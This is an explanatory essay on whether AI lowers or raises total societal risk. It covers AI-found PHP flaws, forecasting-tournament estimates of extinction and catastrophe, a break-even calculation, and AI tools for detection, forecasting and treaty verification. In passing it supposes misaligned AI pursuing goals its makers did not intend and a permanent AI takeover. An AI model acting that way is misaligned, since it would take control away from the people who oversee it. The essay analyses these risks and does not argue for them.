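# Does AI make society safer or more dangerous? AI as a protective technology and as a source of risk

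## What does it mean to ask whether AI makes society safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as interpreting medical scans, writing computer programs or planning experiments. AI can protect people, for example by helping doctors catch a disease early or helping engineers fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. It can also endanger them, either because someone uses it in an attack or because it behaves in ways nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

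Computer security offers an example. In early August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, working partly with AI tools, found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. Anyone who exploited them could run commands on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI had found the same flaws with its own models, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports the company as saying that AI found them before attackers did. About four weeks later Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, described software that instead uses AI to study security patches and write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. A patch shows where the flaw was, so attackers can target any server whose owner hasn't installed it.

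A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both protection and attack. One model can do both. In Google's own tests with the safety filters off, Gemini 4 Carbon, which the company announced on 28 October 2026, scored 88.2% for finding flaws, 54.8% for exploiting them and 71% for repairing them (Cyber Security 360, *Gemini 4 Carbon, Google porta gli agenti AI nella caccia alle falle*, 2026). The scores come from three separate tests with different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the model is better at attack or repair.

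Finding a flaw protects nobody until owners install the fix, and 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Accounts of the damage differ. The PHP Foundation said around 24 October that it had seen no successful attack, while a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University writes in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* that attackers were breaking into systems in four countries within days. Even an exact count of break-ins wouldn't show whether AI made the web safer that autumn, because one would also have to know what would have happened without AI.

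### Safer than what, and for whom?

That "otherwise" is the counterfactual baseline, the alternative we compare AI with. It might be a world with no advanced AI, one where AI arrives more slowly, or one where a company withholds a particular model. A technology's net risk is the danger it adds minus the danger it removes, relative to a stated baseline.

In the PHP case, the choice of baseline can change whether AI made society safer or more dangerous. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit. According to The Vanguard USA, a researcher at Wiz, a security firm that also found the flaws, said that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Compared with a world without capable AI, AI turned a dormant defect into a real danger. But if the baseline is a world where criminals have such models and defenders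 don't use them, the August discovery removed a danger that could have been far worse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the same issue about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to treating the decision to build it as a choice between safety and a gamble. Without it, 170,000 people still die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity remains exposed to other catastrophes. He is right that a world without AI still has risks, but this alone doesn't show that the risks of building superintelligence are smaller.

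The answer also depends on whose safety is at stake. When researchers find software flaws quickly, a website owner who installs patches within the hour benefits, but one stuck on an unsupported version may be worse off, because attackers learn where to look once the flaws are published. A gravely ill person has more reason to want hurried medical progress than a healthy child, who would lose more years if the hurry ended in disaster. Another question is whether to count people who don't exist yet. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people now alive. In the preface to an online version, he says that he set aside the "impersonal" perspective, which extends to all possible future generations, and that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best all things considered must take further factors into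 account.

### Deaths, catastrophes and extinction

Three measures of risk recur in this debate: expected deaths, the chance of a global catastrophe, and the chance of human extinction. Expected deaths are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adding the results. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, which forecasting studies often define as at least 10% of all people within five years.

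The same technology can make society safer by one measure and more dangerous by another. Suppose a technology prevents one million ordinary deaths a year and halves the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10% of humanity, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It also creates a new 0.01% chance each year of killing everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, the lower pandemic risk prevents 400,000 expected deaths a year, while the extinction risk adds 800,000.

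| Measure | Change per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 600,000 fewer | Safer |
| Chance of a global catastrophe | 0.04 percentage points lower | Safer |
| Chance of extinction | 0.01 percentage points higher | More dangerous |

A health minister who focuses on the first row and a philosopher who focuses on the last can disagree about whether to use the technology even if both accept every number.

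Life expectancy and extinction risk diverge much more sharply in Bostrom's simplest model. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They would then live an average of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If launching the system carries a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, life expectancy rises whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, average remaining life rises from 40 years to 140, even though there is a nine in ten chance that everyone dies immediately. Launching is then a large improvement if safety is measured by life expectancy, but a terrible policy if it is measured by extinction risk. The 97% figure is a result about life expectancy under those assumptions,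 and doesn't show that a society ought to accept that level of danger.

The worst-case category is somewhat broader than extinction. Many authors speak of existential risk, the risk of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about such risks, gave two examples of the second kind in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. People would still be alive in both, so an assessment that considered only extinction would leave them out.

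The measures also differ in how much evidence is available for them. Ord told Fitch that technology's overall benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks, and pointed to the long rise in life expectancy. But he added that there have been too few generations of technological progress to know what the rare, extreme events look like. Measuring a chance of about 1% by observation, he said, might take a thousand trials. Such trials are impossible for a catastrophe that would end the series the first time it happened. A good record on ordinary deaths is therefore rather weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

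### How risk adds up over time

A danger that looks negligible in any one year can become serious over a long enough period. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, and it determines the chance of surviving the whole period.

Take a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 99.9%. To get through a century, humanity has to do so a hundred times in a row:

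0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%. Adding up the yearly risks gives a 10% chance of disaster, slightly above the true 9.5%, because the sum still counts the risk in years after a catastrophe has already happened. The gap widens with time. Over a thousand years the yearly risks add up to 100%, yet the chance of survival is still about 37%. With any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival eventually falls towards zero. Someone who cares about the next ten thousand years therefore can't dismiss a yearly risk of 0.1%, even if it is small enough to ignore over ten years.

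### Lasting dangers and one-time dangers

Society faces some dangers only once, so they don't build up year by year in this way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk, which others call transition risk. State risk lasts as long as society stays in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example, because each year that governments keep them brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk is the one-time danger of moving from one condition to another, and the usual example is building the first superintelligence.

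State risks and step risks call for different responses. A state risk accumulates for as long as the state lasts, which is a reason to leave it soon. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that step risks create no general presumption for or against delay. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that delaying superintelligence could help if researchers use the extra years to make the system safer. But state risks keep accumulating during the wait. Bostrom compares this to severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small chance of death every day. The operation carries a larger chance of death in one afternoon but, if it succeeds, removes most of the daily risk.

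The argument that superintelligence would protect us depends on accepting a one-time risk in exchange for a permanently lower hazard rate. Its defenders can admit that building such a system would be among the most dangerous things people have ever done and still claim that it lowers total risk. In a hypothetical case, the transition might carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, and success might cut the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%.

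| Period | Chance of survival without the transition | Chance of survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 86.0% |

The lines cross after about 57 years. Before then the transition has made humanity less likely to survive, and afterwards more likely. (When to make such a transition, if ever, is a harder mathematical question, and its answer depends on how fast safety improves.)

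This argument depends on the hazard rate falling. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could eliminate all further risks, and he says that this follows from the definition. The definition is weak support, because it can't establish whether any system people actually build would have such power, or whether they would let the system use it. The historical record offers little support either. On Ord's account, the risks that humanity poses to itself overtook the natural ones only with the atomic bomb, and new human-made risks are arriving at an increasing pace.

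The other doubtful premise is that AI would be a one-time danger. AI can cause harm through misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, or through misuse, where people deliberately use it to cause harm. Misalignment in the first superintelligence would be a transition risk, but misuse looks more like a state risk, because the danger persists for as long as people who would abuse capable models have access to them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widespread AI "hackers and virologists" would lower the barriers for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. McAleese expects the state risk to be potentially very high if computer hardware becomes so cheap that anyone could create a superintelligence at home. An estimate of "AI risk" is hard to use in any calculation unless it is clear whether it covers misalignment, misuse or both. *Some thoughts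 on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, raises this problem with Ord's well-known figure for "unaligned artificial intelligence" and reports finding no exact definition of that term in his book.

Many of the dangers superintelligence might remove are also transitions, including advanced synthetic biology, which McAleese discusses. If humanity must pass through several such transitions, their order matters. A superintelligence that came first could help with the rest, but hurrying it would leave less time to make it safe. Forecasters disagree widely about how large each of these risks is.

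### Which AI?

People use "AI" for at least three different things. Narrow AI tools do one job, such as reading X-rays or braking a car. Today's general models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, handle a wide range of tasks, and models of this kind helped find the PHP flaws. They also let inexperienced people do things that used to take expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw within six hours in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. He reported the flaw, but a thief with the same models might have kept it secret. The third kind, superintelligence, is still hypothetical.

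People often support claims about one kind with evidence about another. A fall in road deaths thanks to automatic braking would be a good argument for automatic braking, but almost no evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Critics of AI can make the same mistake in reverse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Adler stresses in a review of the book that they are not describing today's AI systems, even those that Anthropic and OpenAI have placed in higher risk categories. Someone could accept their whole argument and still think a current chatbot does more good than harm, and years of harmless chatbots wouldn't refute the argument.

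If companies build superintelligence with methods like today's, the failures of present models are some evidence of what might go wrong later, although that inference needs its own argument. The boundary between present AI and superintelligence is also blurry. Bostrom declines to define superintelligence precisely, and he concedes that it may come through gradual improvement and adoption rather than a single launch.

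A society that declined to build superintelligence could still use narrow AI tools and continue ordinary medical research, which might prevent some of the 170,000 daily deaths in Bostrom's comparison. The deaths prevented this way shouldn't be counted as a result of declining to build superintelligence.

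## How large are the dangers AI could remove, next to those it could add?

AI can only lower total risk if there is enough other risk for it to remove. A system that could deflect any asteroid would hardly change humanity's chance of survival if asteroids were already very unlikely to kill us. Published estimates of the dangers AI could remove vary widely. The firmest estimates are for natural hazards, because humanity has lived with those for so long.

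### Natural dangers

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. It assumes a constant annual hazard rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated gives an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

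Only a species that had survived could do this calculation, so the long record might just reflect luck. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, correcting for this bias never doubles the bound. The bias becomes severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed and very long time before it can do science, which they find implausible. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who objects that the bound ignores how natural shocks might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Those weaknesses include a dependence on power grids, which early humans didn't have.

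Unless those weaknesses matter a great deal, ending every natural threat of extinction would lower humanity's risk of extinction by about a hundredth of a percentage point per century. Any larger reduction has to come from dangers that people create, and our ancestors' survival is no evidence of how large those are.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

Researchers have no long record to consult, so they have mostly asked people for their judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

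Ord offered these numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is reasonable to see some guesswork in them, and note that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the figure for engineered pandemics as too high. They also point out that a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes gave a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. The survey is weak support for Ord's numbers, since its answers were also subjective and came from the same small field.

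The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, drew on a wider group of 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted to compare the experts' forecasts with the superforecasters'. Participants first made forecasts alone and then argued in teams, and they could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

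The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts and award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the others' answers and those who guessed best scored highest. They used the usual threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity within five years, and defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The table compares the tournament's median (middle) answers for extinction with Ord's estimates, which cover the broader category of existential catastrophe.

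| Source of danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

In the last column, the figure for each danger is the median among specialists in that field, but the total comes from experts of all kinds. Some of the specialist panels were tiny. Only seven biology experts answered the final question about extinction from pathogens, according to Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the organisers. The experts weren't a random sample of their professions, because the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of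 effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction risk as a priority.

The ranking changes for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing one by 2100, ahead of AI at 2.13% and pathogens at 1.8%. More than half of the pathogen risk came from natural pathogens, so natural causes matter more than they do for extinction. Superforecasters put the total risk at about 9%, while experts put it at 20%. AI specialists put the risk from AI at 12%, and nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear war at 8%.

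### Newer estimates

The tournament's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Later surveys used different questions and respondents, so their results can't simply replace those forecasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

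In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers cautioned that most people in this group had already concluded that such risks deserve dedicated work. One critic objected that the guest list favoured one set of views even within the field.

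The question behind that 25% covered every cause, not only AI, and included futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The rise from the tournament experts' 6% to 25% therefore doesn't show that the danger quadrupled in four years, or even that anyone changed their mind.

Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but says anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

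### A break-even ledger

Even rough numbers can show how much protection AI would have to provide. Let *A* be the risk that AI itself creates, and *B* the risk from everything else in a world without advanced AI. Suppose AI removes a share *f* of *B*, perhaps by speeding up vaccine development, and adds a share *m* to it, perhaps by helping terrorists. The change in total risk is then approximately:

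A + mB − fB

AI breaks even when this equals zero, which happens at:

f = m + A/B

If *A* = 3%, *B* = 6% and *m* = 10%, then *f* = 0.1 + 0.5, or 60%. AI adds 3 percentage points of danger directly and another 0.6 by making other dangers worse, so it has to remove 3.6 of the original 6 points to break even. If *A* is larger than *B*, AI can't break even, because it can't remove more than 100% of the other risk.

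We can apply the ledger to the published figures by subtracting AI's risk from the total and treating the remainder as *B*. The table keeps *m* at 10%, which is only an assumption.

| Estimates | A | B | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 6.92% | 41% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 160% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.62% | 71% |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 3% | 110% |
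| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 6.7% | 160% |

By the superforecasters' estimates, AI would lower the overall risk of catastrophe if it removed more than about two fifths of the risk from other causes, which is a lot but conceivable. By the experts' estimates, AI would raise the overall risk even if it eliminated nuclear war, pandemics and every other threat. The two groups give similar estimates of the risk from other causes, roughly 7% and 8%, so they reach opposite conclusions almost entirely because they disagree about the risk from AI itself.

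This subtraction is crude, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up. Nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war alone at 8%, which would account for the experts' whole *B* and leave nothing for pandemics. If *B* were 16%, the experts' break-even point for catastrophe would be 85%, so AI could in principle offset the risk it adds, but only by removing that share of the other risks.

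For extinction, the problem is reversed, as the superforecasters' separate figures for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%, far short of the 0.62% in the table. Using 0.09%, AI's own risk is about four times the total risk it could remove, and the superforecasters' figures lead to the same conclusion as the experts'. It would be better to calculate *A*/*B* separately for each participant. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, so the ratio may vary less from person to person than *A* does.

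### Matching the danger with the protection

The superforecasters' figure for AI risk includes the possibility that advanced AI never arrives this century. But an AI that could remove most of the danger from nuclear weapons and pandemics would presumably be very advanced. To know whether such a system would make us safer, we need an estimate of the risk if it is built.

The organisers asked about this in a survey after the tournament. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cheaply replace all kinds of human labour, or that changes the world just as profoundly. According to Hadshar, who reported the AI results with the organisers, the superforecasters who responded had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. At 1%, AI would add more extinction risk than it could remove, because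 the other extinction risk in the table is 0.62%. Among the AI experts who responded, the figure rose from 2% to 6%.

AI would also have to remove a larger share of other risks if its protection came later than its dangers. By the superforecasters' estimates, about 3.1 of the 6.9 percentage points of other catastrophic risk fall before 2050. If AI's dangers begin earlier but its protection only takes effect in 2050, AI would have to remove about three quarters of the remaining risk to offset the risk it adds, instead of 41% of the whole.

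### Has AI already changed the other estimates?

Comparing the dangers AI could remove with those it could add requires an estimate of how dangerous nuclear weapons and pathogens would be without advanced AI. The tournament's participants weren't asked for that. As Williams notes, they gave "all-things-considered" estimates, so they could already have lowered their pandemic forecasts because they expected AI to produce better vaccines, or raised them because they expected it to help terrorists.

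Suppose the superforecasters' 6.92% already assumes that AI removes half of the other risk and adds a tenth. The reported number would then be 60% of the true *B*, which would be 11.5%. AI would lower total risk by about 2.5 percentage points, whereas putting 6.92% straight into the ledger gives a reduction of only 0.6. If forecasters instead expected AI to make the other dangers worse on balance, the reported number would be larger than the true *B*, and the ledger would overstate the harm. Nothing in the medians reveals which adjustment they made, if any. (Forecasts of AI-aided epidemics, which ask about AI's contribution directly, avoid part of this problem.)

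Some events could also be counted in both *A* and *B*. Williams suggests that experts may have had in mind an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If AI specialists count the deaths from that in *A* and biologists count them in *B*, the sum includes them twice.

The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. Ord would count a permanent AI takeover that left most people alive as an existential catastrophe, but under the tournament's definitions it would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. Broadening those definitions to include such a takeover would probably raise *A* more than *B*, because nuclear weapons and viruses can't take over. Comparisons of this kind also have deeper faults, such as treating AI as a single thing that society can either accept or reject.

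People also find it hard to think about tiny probabilities. When the organisers put the extinction questions to members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting under its announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less. The organisers hadn't tested this on the experts or superforecasters.

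### Why the disagreement remains

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to persuade. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, which people can do more comfortably when no result will soon embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

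Low engagement may also explain why the experts barely converged. About half of them dropped out, and one participant complained that written comments were a poor medium for such complicated arguments. In April and May 2023 the organisers therefore tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who all spent far longer on each other's arguments. The worried group began with a probability of roughly 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 0.1% for the sceptics, and again the two sides barely converged. Learning the answer to even the most informative question they found about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

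The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, and a comparison that stops in 2100 makes their disagreement look larger than it would over a longer period.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. These errors matter because doubts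 about whether advanced AI would arrive in time were one of the main arguments for a low estimate of AI risk. The superforecasters' own answers about AGI suggest that dropping those doubts would raise their estimate several-fold.

However, faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is more dangerous. Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

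Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, favour the less worried, but they are a doubtful guide. Hadshar reports that the AI experts with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. With *B* held at 8%, that difference alone would cut the experts' break-even point from 160% to 48%. But the top group contained just five people, and skill at predicting colleagues' answers may have little to do with skill at predicting what will happen by 2100. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

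## How could AI protect society against other dangers?

Proponents describe five ways AI could protect people. It could detect threats earlier, speed up the design of countermeasures, give decision-makers better forecasts and advice, help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and make other AI systems safer. In each case the model only produces information, such as a warning or a design, and people have to take several more steps before it prevents a disaster.

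*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, sorts the most promising tools into three classes. Epistemic tools help people anticipate what is coming and decide how to respond. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Risk-targeted tools address one particular danger, such as pandemics. Forethought considers rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, so it wants many of these tools mainly to protect people from AI itself.

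### Detecting threats and designing countermeasures

Early detection works only if a model picks a suspicious pattern out of a large amount of data, an expert confirms it, and someone in authority acts in time. Forethought's examples include screening systems that stop people from making dangerous viruses and monitoring that could reveal secret weapons projects without exposing everyone's private affairs.

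The response is the step most likely to fail, because serious threats are rare and most alarms are false. Suppose one in 10,000 orders at a laboratory supplier is dangerous, and a model catches 99% of the dangerous orders but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it flags about 101, of which 100 are harmless. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop checking carefully. A model that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless orders would help a lot, because about half of its alarms would be real, but someone would still have to refuse the dangerous orders.

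Countermeasures such as vaccines and software patches go through design, testing, production and distribution. AI speeds up design most directly, but design may take only a small part of the total time. If a vaccine takes three months to design and nine to test, make and deliver, designing it ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 9.3. AI might also shorten some of the later steps, for example by helping to plan trials, but factories take time to build and people can refuse a vaccine. Software patches have a similar weakness, as the PHP flaws showed.

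### Forecasts and advice

A forecast helps prevent a disaster if it is accurate, answers a question that matters to someone with power, and leads that person to act differently. The evidence that AI can make accurate forecasts has become much stronger in 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters predict the same events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores for every season so far.

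| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps could be due to chance, although this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have a modest lead. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

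An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That contest is weaker evidence, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

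A third test compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the study worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work differently, and forecast better, in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals made new forecasts every season.

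Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5 was given market prices, and its forecasts correlated almost perfectly with them (0.994). A system that repeats market prices can score well on questions that thousands of people have already bet on, but it may be of little use in a crisis that no market covers.

Decision-makers also need forecasts that these tournaments don't provide, of what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Deaths are more likely in evacuated cities, for example, because governments evacuate when danger is near, not because evacuations kill people. To test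 whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do with a real war.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check, and Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) acknowledges that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. But forecasting is most likely to fail when people try to use the forecasts. A president who hears that there is a 3% chance of nuclear war next year still doesn't know what to do about it. Telling the Future also suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than making them accurate. Forethought adds that somebody inside a government or company has to risk their reputation to champion a new tool. If people then trust the tool too much, they may make bad decisions with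 more confidence than before.

### Negotiating and verifying agreements

Some dangers persist because both sides would accept a deal but can't find one, or don't trust each other to keep it. AI could search through far more possible bargains than diplomats have time to consider. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes systems that would negotiate on people's behalf and find complicated bargains in minutes. Forethought also suggests that an AI could be a confidential go-between. Each of two governments could tell it the least it would accept, and the AI would reveal only whether a deal is possible.

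Secrecy is also an obstacle to verification, because countries often refuse inspections that might reveal more than whether they are complying. An AI inspector could in principle examine a weapons site and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". According to Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, this depends on the AI being secure enough for people to trust it with sensitive information. That condition would be hard to meet, because each government would suspect a system built by its rival.

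Suppose both sides do trust the inspector. A country that cheats gains *G* if it gets away with it and suffers a penalty *P* if the inspector catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating pays whenever:

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dP*

If the gain from cheating is three times the penalty, a violator can expect to lose only if the inspector catches more than 75% of violations. AI that raised the detection rate, *d*, from 60% to 90% could therefore make a treaty workable. But if nobody is willing to punish violators, the penalty, *P*, is zero, and they can expect to gain at any detection rate below 100%. Enforcement is the weakest step, and better detection does little to fix it. Forethought raises the possibility of letting AI systems enforce some treaty terms, which governments would have to agree to first.

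These tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that they could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools that let people make binding commitments could be especially dangerous, because they would make threats more credible and so make extortion easier. They might also commit humanity to choices it later regrets and can't undo.

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change

AI helps most with dangers that persist because society lacks ideas or expert labour. That shortage is fairly small for asteroids. Astronomers have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Software can help find the remaining asteroids in telescope images, but someone still has to pay for the telescopes and have a spacecraft ready years before an impact.

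Supervolcanoes are different, because nobody knows how to prevent a very large eruption, though a sufficiently capable AI might find a way. The main global danger is that volcanic particles would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Countries can already prepare for that by storing food and planning how to grow more under dim skies, which mostly takes money. Humans have also survived both hazards throughout our species' history, which limits how high the extinction risk from them could be and therefore how much AI could reduce it.

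Climate change is mainly a problem of investment, construction time and political agreement. Countries know how to generate electricity without fossil fuels, and a better plan wouldn't by itself persuade them to close profitable coal plants. But AI could make agreement less necessary by helping researchers invent cheaper batteries or cleaner ways to make steel. If these saved companies money, companies would adopt them without a treaty. AI also uses a lot of electricity, so it could raise or lower emissions overall. Forethought mentions that if hunger makes wars more likely, AI that improves crops might make them less likely.

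### Using AI to make AI safer

A shortage of experts is a more plausible bottleneck for work on AI's own dangers. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, still depends on a fairly small number of people. Forethought argues that if AI could do much of this work, a problem that looked impossible to solve in time might become solvable with enough computing power.

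Success in alignment research would matter more for total risk than anything AI might do about asteroids. By the tournament experts' estimates, AI's own risk of catastrophe (12%) is larger than all the other risk it could remove (8%), so AI could not offset it. If better alignment research halved AI's own risk to 6%, AI could offset it, but would still have to remove 75% of the other risk, or 85% if it also made the other dangers a tenth worse, as in the break-even ledger.

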